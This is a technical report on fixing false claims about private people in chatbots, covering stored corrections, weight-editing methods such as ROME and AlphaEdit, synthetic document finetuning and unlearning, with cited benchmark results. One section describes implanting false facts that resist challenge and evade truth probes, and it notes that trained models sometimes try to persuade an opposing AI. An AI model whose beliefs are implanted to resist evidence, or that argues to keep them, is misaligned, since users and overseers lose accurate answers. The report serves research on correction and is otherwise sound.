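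### When search results contradict the record

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so the record may compete with several web pages as well as the model's memory. For example, the surgeon's record gives the jury's 2022 verdict acquitting her, but the search may return five articles from 2021 about the upcoming trial.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on supplied texts that contradicted each other and found that none was good at resolving the conflicts. The models consistently favoured earlier evidence. A company can use this by putting the record before the search results, but that is a crude fix, because the models would favour the record just as much if it were wrong.

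A false story can also have an advantage if it appears in both the training text and the search results. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models given conflicting passages tended to follow the one that agreed with their training. A record that contradicts both the model's memory and a page on the first screen of results may therefore correct the answer less often than the simple tests suggest.

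It would help if the software compared each page with the record before the model saw it and added a note next to any disputed sentence, such as "a jury acquitted her in 2022". The software could leave out pages that the reviewer has already found to be fabricated. For the old trial reports, a note is better than removal because it helps users understand articles they may find later.

Sometimes the search result is right and the record is out of date. Suppose the accountant really does embezzle money in 2028 and a court convicts her. If the record always overrode the web, the chatbot would keep telling employers that she has no conviction for embezzlement. When a reliable page is newer than the record's last check and reports something the reviewer could not have known, the software should stop relying on the record for that point and send it back for review. Until someone reviews it, the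 chatbot can attribute the new claim to its source.

The software should not treat every new page this way, or anyone could cancel a correction by republishing the old accusation under today's date. The new page has to contain new evidence, such as a court's name and the date of a judgment. A program can look for those details, but a person should decide whether they are genuine.

### Copies that the company does not control

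A stored correction works only where the company's software runs. OpenAI apparently did not apply its name filter to the API, but it could apply stored corrections there as well as in ChatGPT. However, other companies that use OpenAI's technology add their own prompts and search results. Microsoft's Bing, for example, has used that technology, possibly with Microsoft's own instructions. Even if OpenAI inserts the accountant's record, Microsoft's software could retrieve a page that contradicts it. She may have to send a separate request to every company whose product misdescribes her.

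Correcting answers is even harder with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sutradhar and Roger could retrain Qwen3-8B as they liked because they had their own copy. Its developer can't insert a record into a conversation on somebody else's computer, and usually won't know that the conversation took place. Zittrain expects that if many variants of open models come into use, bad answers will be harder to correct in one place. He adds that people may also take any single answer less seriously, which would reduce the harm. An accountant could still be harmed if a prospective employer relied on a bad answer from one of the variants.

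A developer could publish its corrections for others to install. But the file would contain the names of thousands of people along with the accusations they wanted gone, and blackmailers could use it. The developer could publish only hashes of the names, but anyone who suspected that Jane Roe was on the list could hash her name and check. People who run copies of the model might also not install the file.

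For downloaded copies of a model to include a correction, the developer has to make it in the weights before releasing them. Copies that people have already downloaded will not change.

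## Editing a fact in the model's weights

Developers have two main ways to edit a fact in the weights. Locate-and-edit methods calculate a small change to a few weights, while synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on generated texts. Both can change what a model says about a person, but locate-and-edit methods do much worse in realistic tests than their early scores suggested.

### Where a model keeps a fact

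A language model processes text in layers, often dozens. For every token, each layer updates a list of numbers called a *vector*. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while its feed-forward part works on each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a language model that recall facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every vector it computed while predicting "Seattle". Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved vector at a time, to see which ones brought back the right answer.

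Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

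Some editing methods treat the feed-forward part of a layer as a store of *key-value pairs*. The key is a vector that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle. The layer multiplies the key by a weight matrix, *W*, to get the value, a vector that makes later layers more likely to predict "Seattle". To change the fact, an engineer changes *W* so that the same key gives a different value.

### ROME's calculation

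Meng and colleagues call their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It has three steps:

1. **Find the key, *k\**.** The software runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, and averages the keys at the name's last token.
2. **Find the value, *v\**.** The software searches for an output vector that makes the new answer probable. It also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
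3. **Change the weights.** The software replaces *W* with a new matrix, *W′*.

The new matrix is

*W′* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v\** − *Wk\**) / ((*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**)

Here *Wk\** is the old value, so *v\** − *Wk\** is the change the edit has to make. The superscript ᵀ means transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix *C* records which keys are common, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The software estimates *C* from Wikipedia text by multiplying each key by its own transpose and adding up the results. *Λ* is the required change divided by a single number, because a row times a column is a number. *Λ* is still a column, so multiplying it by the row (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ gives a matrix that can be added to *W*.

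Multiplying *W′* by *k\** gives exactly *v\**. Any other key *k* gives its old value plus a fraction of the same change:

(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**)

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, and *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If *k\** = (1, 0) and *v\** = (0, 1), then *Λ* = (−1, 1), and *W′* has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
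|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with the edited key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), similar to the edited key | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeds, and the key at right angles to *k\** keeps its value. But the value of the similar key, which could belong to a person with a similar name, shifts by 60% of the change, although nobody wanted to edit it.

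Two women named Jane Roe would be worse off, because their names consist of the same tokens. The model also reads from left to right, so words after a name cannot affect the key at its last token. "Jane Roe, the accountant" and "Jane Roe, the violinist" therefore have the same key at "Roe". Words before the name could separate the two women, but ROME averages the key over random preceding words. An edit saying that Jane Roe has no conviction would probably change the answer about every Jane Roe. An engineer could instead edit the longer phrase "the Leeds accountant Jane Roe", but the edit may not work for users who type only her name. These are predictions based on how ROME works, and a company should test them before relying on the method.

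Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of deliberately false statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the question. They also asked about related subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other buildings in Seattle after an edit that placed the Space Needle in Paris. The correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of these cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact also scored 100% on the edited question, but only 40.4% on related subjects.

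An edit can also lead the model to make up other claims about the person. When the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it also credited him with inventing the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model will guess at plausible new claims that have no basis. If a company edits a model to say that a jury acquitted a surgeon, the model may also make up what the witnesses said.

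### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. The same group then developed MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes. It edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its change to *W* for one batch of edits as

*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*K*₁ contains the keys of the facts to edit, *K*₀ contains keys whose values should stay the same, and *R* contains the changes needed in the edited keys' values. ROME makes the edited key give exactly the new value, but MEMIT balances making the edits against preserving other keys' values. If *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ is the identity matrix in the two-number example, the edited key's value moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The similar key's value moves half as far as it did under ROME, to (0.3, 1.1).

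AlphaEdit is designed to avoid this compromise. Fang and colleagues estimate *K*₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and look for directions, called the *null space* of *K*₀, in which those keys have almost no component. A projection matrix, *P*, removes every part of a change that lies outside this null space. Then *ΔPK*₀ = 0, so (*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, and every key in the sample still gives its old value.

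Suppose that in the example we protect the similar key, (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6), so the edit must use it. If we leave out the terms that keep changes small, the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edited key gives (0, 1) as intended, and the protected key keeps its value. But the key (0, 1), whose value ROME did not change, now gives (0.75, 0.25).

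A key with only two numbers allows no other change, but real keys have thousands of numbers and allow many more. Still, the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and a private person is unlikely to appear in 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. A company could add the keys of known namesakes to the sample, which would help someone with a similar name but not another Jane Roe. Her key is almost the same as the one the company wants to edit, so protecting it would remove nearly the whole edit.

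Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and confirmed most of the published scores. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable in 99% of cases, and in 93% when they reworded the question. But the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89% to 69%, almost exactly as in the original experiment. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it fell from 85% to 60%. One edit should do far less damage than 2,000, but the results show that AlphaEdit's guarantee does not cover everything a user might ask about.

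### Training on invented documents

Synthetic document finetuning makes no attempt to find where a fact is stored. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use this procedure:

1. They write several paragraphs about a world in which the chosen fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and comes up with specific ideas for each type.
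3. The language model writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict all this text, much as in pretraining. To save computing power, they train a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

The documents for one fact total about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, not counting training. Fewer documents can be enough, since the new fact usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Generating 10,000 would cost about $20 with Haiku.

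The variety of the training documents mattered more than their apparent authority. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, made little difference. Training on many paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but the model was worse at using the fact in other contexts.

This method suits the accountant better than ROME does, because ROME can only link one subject to one answer, while a document can explain that there are two women named Jane Roe. The company could generate professional profiles, newspaper corrections and court reports that each make clear which woman they are about.

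The training can also make a model bring up the fact when nobody asked. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked how the US drug regulator generally evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, the model offered Relyvrio as an example. They reduced these mentions by adding the ordinary web pages and putting a marker at the start of each generated document, which taught the model to associate the topic with the marker. The model still mentioned the drug somewhat more often than before training.

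Documents that deny the murder story about Holmen could therefore make a model bring it up when someone asks only about Trondheim. Generating documents about his actual life that leave out the accusation would be better, although these might not displace the false story.

### Whether a single edit works

Early papers on model editing reported success rates close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits would work in ordinary use. They took questions from three popular question-answering datasets, found the ones a model got wrong, and edited in the right answers. One question was whom the photographer Grete Stern had married. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

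The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on these questions, first with the usual test and then with a more realistic one.

| Method | Approach | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning on the new fact | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Locate and edit | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Locate and edit | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | A second network predicts the weight change | 94.2% | 33.3% |
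| WISE | Extra memory inside the model | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Extra memory inside the model | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The average of 38.5% somewhat understates the performance of locate-and-edit methods, because WISE and GRACE lower it. ROME reached 69.1% on the newer Llama 3 8B, or 57.0% with reworded questions. Even with the original wording, almost a third of ROME's single edits failed on the question they were supposed to fix.

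Much of the gap comes from *teacher forcing*, a test method in which the software gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only the next token. The right answer about Grete Stern is "Horacio Coppola". If the model starts with the wrong first name, which a real user would see, the software replaces it with "Horacio" and still gives the model credit for "Coppola".

The usual test also cuts off the answer once it is as long as the correct one. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 78.3% with this cut-off and 55.6% when the answer ran until the model ended it. Some edited models kept repeating the right answer. Others followed it with something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Repetition is less serious because a company could filter it out quite easily, but a chatbot that correctly says the accountant has no conviction and then adds a false claim about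 a different scandal has not been corrected.

Yang and colleagues found that single edits caused few problems on unrelated questions. They took those questions from a general set, however, so the result is weak evidence of how an edit affects answers about people who share the subject's name.

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with the usual tests. Before any editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three popular test sets. The researchers therefore collected questions that each model got wrong. Fine-tuning, which had scored nearly 100% on the older sets, corrected only about 60% of errors in two of the three models.

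The two most successful methods in that study left the original weights unchanged. One put the new fact in the prompt, though the model often abandoned it when a user objected. The other was GRACE, which had come last in the tests by Yang and colleagues. GRACE seems to work when a question arrives in exactly the form used for the edit and to fail when anything about the question changes, so its high score is weak evidence of how it would handle real users' questions.

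### When a denial reinforces the accusation

People naturally write a correction as a denial, such as "Jane Roe is not an embezzler." Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that locate-and-edit methods can turn such a denial into the opposite of the intended result.

Researchers used nine methods to edit facts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. When given the words "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still tended to continue with "English". The researchers also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother language "is not English" and then asking what her native language is. The models again tended to answer "English".

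The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the answer named in the edit after AlphaEdit was applied. Only the first column of percentages should be high.

| Question set | Edited with "is", asked with "is" | Edited with "is", asked with "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
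| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

Liu and colleagues think the edit mainly links the name to the new word and largely ignores the words between them. If they are right, a company that edits in "Jane Roe is not an embezzler" may strengthen the link between her name and embezzlement.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers measured this after making 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so accumulated damage may have contributed. On Wiki-CounterFact, the model rarely gave the edited answer to a negated question. "Her mother language is not" is also an odd sentence to complete, because almost any language would be right.

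The last column is harder to dismiss, because "What is her native language?" is an ordinary question. Even on Wiki-CounterFact, more than a third of the time the model gave the answer that the edit had denied. A company that uses these methods should therefore state what is true and leave the accusation out of the edit. That is easy for a wrong birthday but much harder for Holmen, because no single positive sentence can replace "did not murder anyone." A method that makes the model stop telling the story may serve him better.

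Liu and colleagues also had the edited models label statements as true or false. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with AlphaEdit, produced the new answer for 86.0% of the Multi-CounterFact edits but labeled the matching statement true in only 31.2% of cases. An employer may well ask "Is it true that Jane Roe has no convictions?", and the model's answer could contradict the one it gives to a general question about her record.

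### How firmly the model holds the new fact

In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning on 24 false facts. They implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in the other tests. Some facts were absurd, such as a different law of gravity, and others were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

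To test generality, the researchers checked whether the model used a fact when the question did not mention it. After teaching it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had it write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models usually applied facts they had learned from documents or from the prompt, except for the most absurd ones, but mostly failed to apply facts edited in with AlphaEdit.

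**Robustness.** The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had another AI model argue against the implanted fact for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the fact and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Prompted models often gave it up, and AlphaEdit did badly here too. In a separate test of Qwen3 32B, letting a document-trained model reason for longer made almost no difference.

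**Internal representation.** The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell true statements from false ones. These probes classified most facts implanted by prompting or documents as true. The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, training probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of them, but missed all the facts implanted through documents about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

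AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it edits short statements and these facts were stories. The researchers had to break each story into single sentences, and found that a sentence with enough context was often too long to edit cleanly. But complaints about AI models often concern stories too. For example, "Brian Hood reported the bribery, and others committed it" fits AlphaEdit's format no better than the researchers' examples did.

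All 24 facts were false, so the results may not apply directly to true corrections, which should often be easier to implant. Training worked better for facts that were more plausible to the model beforehand, and a model's training data contains little or nothing that contradicts the truth about an ordinary accountant. If an edited model searches the web, it is also more likely to find pages that support a true correction than a false one.

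Hood is a harder case, because his name appears near "bribery" in many accurate articles. The new documents would have to correct the model's account of who did what without weakening its knowledge of the scandal. The experiment also did not test whether training on one person changes what the model says about others with the same name.

The results are also worrying because plausible lies took hold especially well, and most lies in correction requests are plausible. If the convicted Jane Roe fools the reviewer, document training will make the model keep repeating her story even when a user presents good evidence against it. Prompting's weakness is useful here, because a model that drops a supplied fact when users challenge it can also drop a false one. A company should therefore require stronger evidence to change weights than to add a stored correction.

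### Linked facts, reversed questions and other languages

Correcting one fact should often change several others. A model may have said that an accountant was convicted, that she went to prison, and that a court banned her from running a company. If she was never convicted, the other two claims are also false, but editing the first does not automatically correct them.

Huang and colleagues tested such links with questions that take several steps to answer. When a model learns that OpenAI's chief scientist is now Jakub Pachocki, not Ilya Sutskever, it should also change its answer about the chief scientist's birthplace from Russia to Poland. Most methods they tested did worse on these questions than the unedited model. Putting the fact in the prompt helped slightly at best.

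*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this is difficult. An edit specifies how the model should respond to one sentence. Infinitely many settings of the weights would produce that response, and they can produce different responses to everything else. The setting the company gets depends on details of the method that nobody fully understands.

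An edit can also affect answers to other questions about the same person. Ye and colleagues edited three models with MEMIT, then asked other questions about the same subjects. In 70% to 75% of cases, the models gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one. If a company edited the accountant's employer to "Harris & Co", for example, the model might become more likely to say "Harris & Co" when asked where she studied. The same kind of question about a different subject triggered the edited answer in only 18% to 21% of cases, so here too the edit seems to attach mainly to the name.

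An edit usually changes a fact in only one direction. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, engineers have to edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". ROME has the same limitation because it stores the new fact under the key of the subject the sentence names first.

This matters a lot for accusations. A company could correct every answer to "Has Jane Roe ever committed a crime?" and the model could still name her when someone asks which Leeds accountants have stolen from clients. The company would need another edit for the reversed question, which has the crime as its subject. If both women are called Jane Roe, even the correct answer to that question contains the accountant's name, so the model must also distinguish the two women. Training documents can cover both directions if their designer includes the reversed one.

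An edit made in English may also fail in other languages. Holmen's name is spelled the same in Norwegian and English, so the edit has a reasonable chance of affecting both. In Russian or Japanese, his name is written in different characters, which means different tokens and probably a different key. The edited answer might also fail to carry over, because ROME chooses *v\** to make particular words in one language probable. With document training, a company can generate some of the texts in other languages, which should help. For Holmen, it would make sense to test Norwegian first, since his neighbours are most likely to use it.

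### The case for editing

Ye and colleagues think the pessimism about editing comes partly from old models and unnatural tests. Researchers often have a model complete a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is". The model has to give the position immediately, without first working out who the father was. A current chatbot can write down that intermediate step, so it can recall an edited fact and combine it with others it already has.

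When Ye and colleagues applied older editing methods to recent models and asked complex questions in an ordinary chat, the models used the edited fact correctly in a high proportion of their answers, and more capable models did better. These findings are a convincing reply to the results on linked facts, because most of those results came from models with 7 or 8 billion weights that could not reason well in the first place. The findings do less to resolve the problem of namesakes, since reasoning from a fact does not help when the edit has attached it to the wrong Jane Roe.

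The defenders' argument about weak baselines also has some merit, because some reported failures may be due to poor settings. Ye and colleagues changed only a few settings of an existing method and beat MEMIT-LTI, a more elaborate method designed to stop edits from spreading to other questions. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME on Llama 2 7B, although Meng and colleagues had used a version of fine-tuning as an example of what goes wrong.

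Newer methods have improved too. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, introduced GLIME, which trains on the new fact and, at the same time, on pairs of better and worse answers to unrelated prompts. The pairs are meant to keep the model's general way of answering from drifting while it learns the fact. The researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B with one fact after another from MQuAKE and let it write its answers freely:

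| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 60.4% | 83.0% |
| Gives it when the question is reworded | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Answers questions that need several steps | 7.9% | 18.4% |
| Leaves unrelated answers unchanged | 20.9% | 37.9% |

GLIME is clearly better, and 80% on reworded questions is a respectable result without teacher forcing. But questions with several steps remain difficult, and most unrelated answers changed over the long series of edits. LightEdit, which stores its facts outside the model, changed far fewer unrelated answers, though in different tests.

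Document training is currently the best-supported method for making a single important correction. Slocum and colleagues found that it worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, with the strongest results in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried. A company that runs its own chatbot should still usually start with a stored correction, because it can withdraw it in seconds if the requester turns out to have lied. Document training makes more sense for a model that the developer is about to release for download, if the evidence for the correction is strong and the documents distinguish the person from others with the same name.

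## Making the model forget a statement or a person

To stop a model from generating an invented story, such as the one about Holmen, a company might use unlearning instead of editing. An edit specifies the new answer, but most unlearning methods only make the old one less likely. The model can then generate a different false story, and the old story often comes back.

### What the model answers afterwards

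After unlearning, people will still ask the model who Arve Hjalmar Holmen is. It may respond that it has no information, or it may make something up, as it apparently did the first time. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested unlearning on famous people and found that training a model to refuse usually produced refusals, while methods that train it away from its old answer tended to produce wrong answers. Such methods could replace the false murder claim about Holmen with another false accusation, which would help him little.

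The company also has to decide how much the model should forget. The accountant Jane Roe wants the conviction removed but would like the chatbot to be able to state where she works. A woman hiding from a violent partner may want the model to forget everything about her.

Jin and colleagues tested removing everything a model has learned about a person. In their example, a model that forgets Stephen King should no longer be able to identify the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to identify the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Removing one statement takes more precision, because the model should forget the accountant's conviction but retain the information about her job, her employer and the other Jane Roe's conviction.

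### Invented claims with no source text

Researchers usually want an unlearned model to behave as if it had never seen certain texts. The surest way to do this is *exact unlearning*. Developers divide the training data into parts in advance. To remove a text, they go back to a copy of the model saved before that text was introduced and retrain from there without it.

This does not help Holmen because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, invented information was never in the training data. If no article accused him, there is nothing to remove. The original ChatGPT already met the usual definition of having forgotten the murders, and a retrained model could invent the story again.

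The company can train against the model's own output instead. It would ask the model about Holmen many times, collect the accusations and use them as the *forget set*, the texts or question-answer pairs that the method has to remove. It does not seem to matter that these texts are false. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, had GPT-4 label the items in a forget set as correct or incorrect, then built sets with 0% to 100% correct items and found that unlearning worked about equally well with all of them.

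But those tests used people the model had learned a lot about. Journalists could not reproduce the Holmen story, so the company might have only one example to train against. Making that example less likely may not stop the model from generating a different accusation against Holmen.

### Three ways to train a model to forget

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer to a question in the forget set. Ordinary training on that answer would make it more likely by lowering −log *p*.

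**Gradient ascent** does the opposite. To protect everything else, developers usually add a *retain set*, examples that the model should still get right, and then minimise

(average of log *p* over the forget set) − (average of log *p* over the retain set)

The first part makes the unwanted answers less likely, and the second keeps the other answers likely. Because log *p* has no lower limit, the method keeps reducing the probability of the unwanted answers long after the model has stopped giving them, which can ruin the model's other abilities.

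**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** pushes less as the answer becomes rarer. It compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability in the original model, and replaces the first part of the formula with the average of

−log σ(*β* log(*p*₀/*p*)) = log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*)

Here σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and the setting *β* controls how soon the push fades. The table shows how hard each method still pushes log *p* down when *β* = 1.

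| Probability of the old answer | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original model | 1 | 0.50 |
| One tenth of the original | 1 | 0.09 |
| One hundredth of the original | 1 | 0.01 |

**Training towards "I don't know"** is ordinary training with a refusal as the right answer. It minimises

−(average of log *p*("I don't know") over the forget set's questions) − (average of log *p* over the retain set)

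This changes how the model responds to a question, but the formula does not target the old information when it comes up in other ways.

Some papers call this third method direct preference optimisation (DPO). Jin and colleagues use the same name for a different method, in which a model is trained to prefer made-up descriptions of a person to its original ones. A company should never use the second method on a real person who has complained about false statements.

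### Jane Roe's employer and her namesake

Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "Jane Roe, an accountant at Harris & Co, was convicted of embezzlement." Gradient ascent on the whole sentence also makes "accountant" and "Harris & Co" less likely, so the model may forget where she works. The company can avoid some of this by training only on the disputed words. But that still makes "embezzlement" less likely after the name Jane Roe, so the model also becomes less likely to mention the conviction of another Jane Roe who really was convicted.

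NPO pushes in the same direction, so it has the same problem with the namesake, though it should do less damage because its push weakens as the statement becomes less likely. Training towards "I don't know" does not directly make the employer's name less likely, but the model may learn to refuse any question containing "Jane Roe", including questions about the violinist's concerts, and perhaps questions about Harris & Co.

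The retain set should therefore include questions about the firm, the accountant's career and the other woman's trial. This works only if the questions contain details that distinguish the two women. If "What did Jane Roe do?" appears in both the forget set and the retain set, the two sets train the model in opposite directions.

Making a model forget a statement about one person could also affect strangers. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, calculated how a small model's weights would have to change to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". The changes for similar sentences about other capitals were largely the same, with an overlap of up to 84%. If the same is true of criminal convictions, unlearning one person's embezzlement conviction might weaken what the model knows about other people's.

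The overlap was only about 50% with German and Spanish translations of the sentence, and weak with Russian and Portuguese ones. So the company may have to make the model unlearn an accusation separately in each language.

### Tests on real people and invented authors

The RWKU benchmark covers 200 of the world's most famous people. Researchers give the unlearning method only a name or short description, and the model generates its own texts about the person to serve as the forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the people to forget and 11,379 about related subjects, which the model should still answer correctly. Jin and colleagues had the model forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people.

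The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The scores measure roughly how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, so the first three columns should be low and the last should be high.

| Method | Direct questions | Fill in the blank | Indirect or manipulative questions | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.9 | 26.2 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
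| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Made-up descriptions (DPO) | 38.5 | 46.3 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| "I don't know" | 13.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

The last row shows that direct questions can be misleading. The model refused most of them, but it usually completed Wikipedia sentences correctly when the researchers left a gap in them. An employer whose question about Jane Roe is refused might still get the accusation by typing "Jane Roe was convicted of" and letting the model continue.

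The model also refused questions about related subjects. Its score on direct questions about them fell from 85.3 to 45.6, but its fill-in score fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model still had most of this knowledge but refused too often, which supports the worry about Harris & Co.

Several ways of asking were good at bringing back forgotten facts, such as offering multiple-choice answers or describing the facts and asking for the name.

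Telling the model in its prompt to act as if it had forgotten the person worked best on Llama 3. But on Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, the overall score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0.

TOFU, another widely used benchmark, covers 200 authors whom GPT-4 made up. Researchers train a model on questions and answers about all of them, then try to make it forget some. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can also train a comparison model without any information about the ones to be forgotten.

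TOFU's *forget quality* measures how similar the unlearned model is to the comparison model. For each question, researchers calculate a ratio comparing the probabilities a model gives to several wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios differ. The score is the test's *p*-value, so a high score means that the test did not detect a difference.

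Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the version of TOFU with the fewest authors to forget. Gradient ascent raised forget quality from 0.001 to 0.165, which passes at the usual 5% level, but the model's overall score on what it should have kept fell from 0.63 to 0.33. NPO reached the same forget quality and lowered that score to 0.30.

Neither benchmark is very close to the accountant's case. RWKU's people are extremely famous, and the model learns about TOFU's fictional writers through brief extra training just before the test. Sondej and colleagues left TOFU out of their experiments because inserted facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is. RWKU also describes each person unambiguously, so it does not measure harm to namesakes.

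### Editing in a refusal

Methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit can make a model forget a fact by changing its answer to "I don't know". In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods. In one test, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had to forget 40 of 217 general facts, such as who wrote a book. In another, they had to forget 20 of 400 facts the researchers had just taught them about invented contracts.

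The table shows how much of the right answer Llama 2 still gave for the general facts. Before unlearning, the figure was 82%.

| Method | Facts to forget | Same facts, reworded questions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 30% | 42% | 62% |
| "I don't know" training | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| ROME | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| WISE | 28% | 46% | 76% |
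| AlphaEdit | 8% | 14% | 69% |

Gradient ascent alone and ROME forgot nearly everything because they broke the model. AlphaEdit clearly did best, and it coped well with reworded questions.

AlphaEdit did less well in other tests. On the contracts, it left Llama 2 with 5% of the facts to forget but only 25% of those to keep, while gradient ascent with a retain set left 25% of the facts to forget and 80% of those to keep. The contract facts resemble one another closely, as facts about two namesakes would, so AlphaEdit may also do poorly in Jane Roe's case. On the general facts, it left the newer Llama 3.1 8B with 52% of what it was supposed to remove.

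ROME's failure can be partly fixed. ROME breaks down when it has to make many separate edits, but here every edit has the same new answer, a refusal, so the edits can be combined. When the researchers joined five questions into one and edited in a single refusal, ROME did almost as well as AlphaEdit on 80 facts.

AlphaEdit sometimes replaced the forgotten answer with stray text, such as a time of day. To prevent this, the researchers had the model write a suitable refusal to each question before the edit, for example "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." In ratings by twenty people, AlphaEdit's answers then scored higher for trustworthiness and for how well they fitted the questions.

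A company would have to adapt this for accusations. "I have no knowledge of Jane Roe's embezzlement" fits the question, but it also suggests that the embezzlement happened. "I have no reliable information about a criminal record" would be safer.

### How removed information comes back

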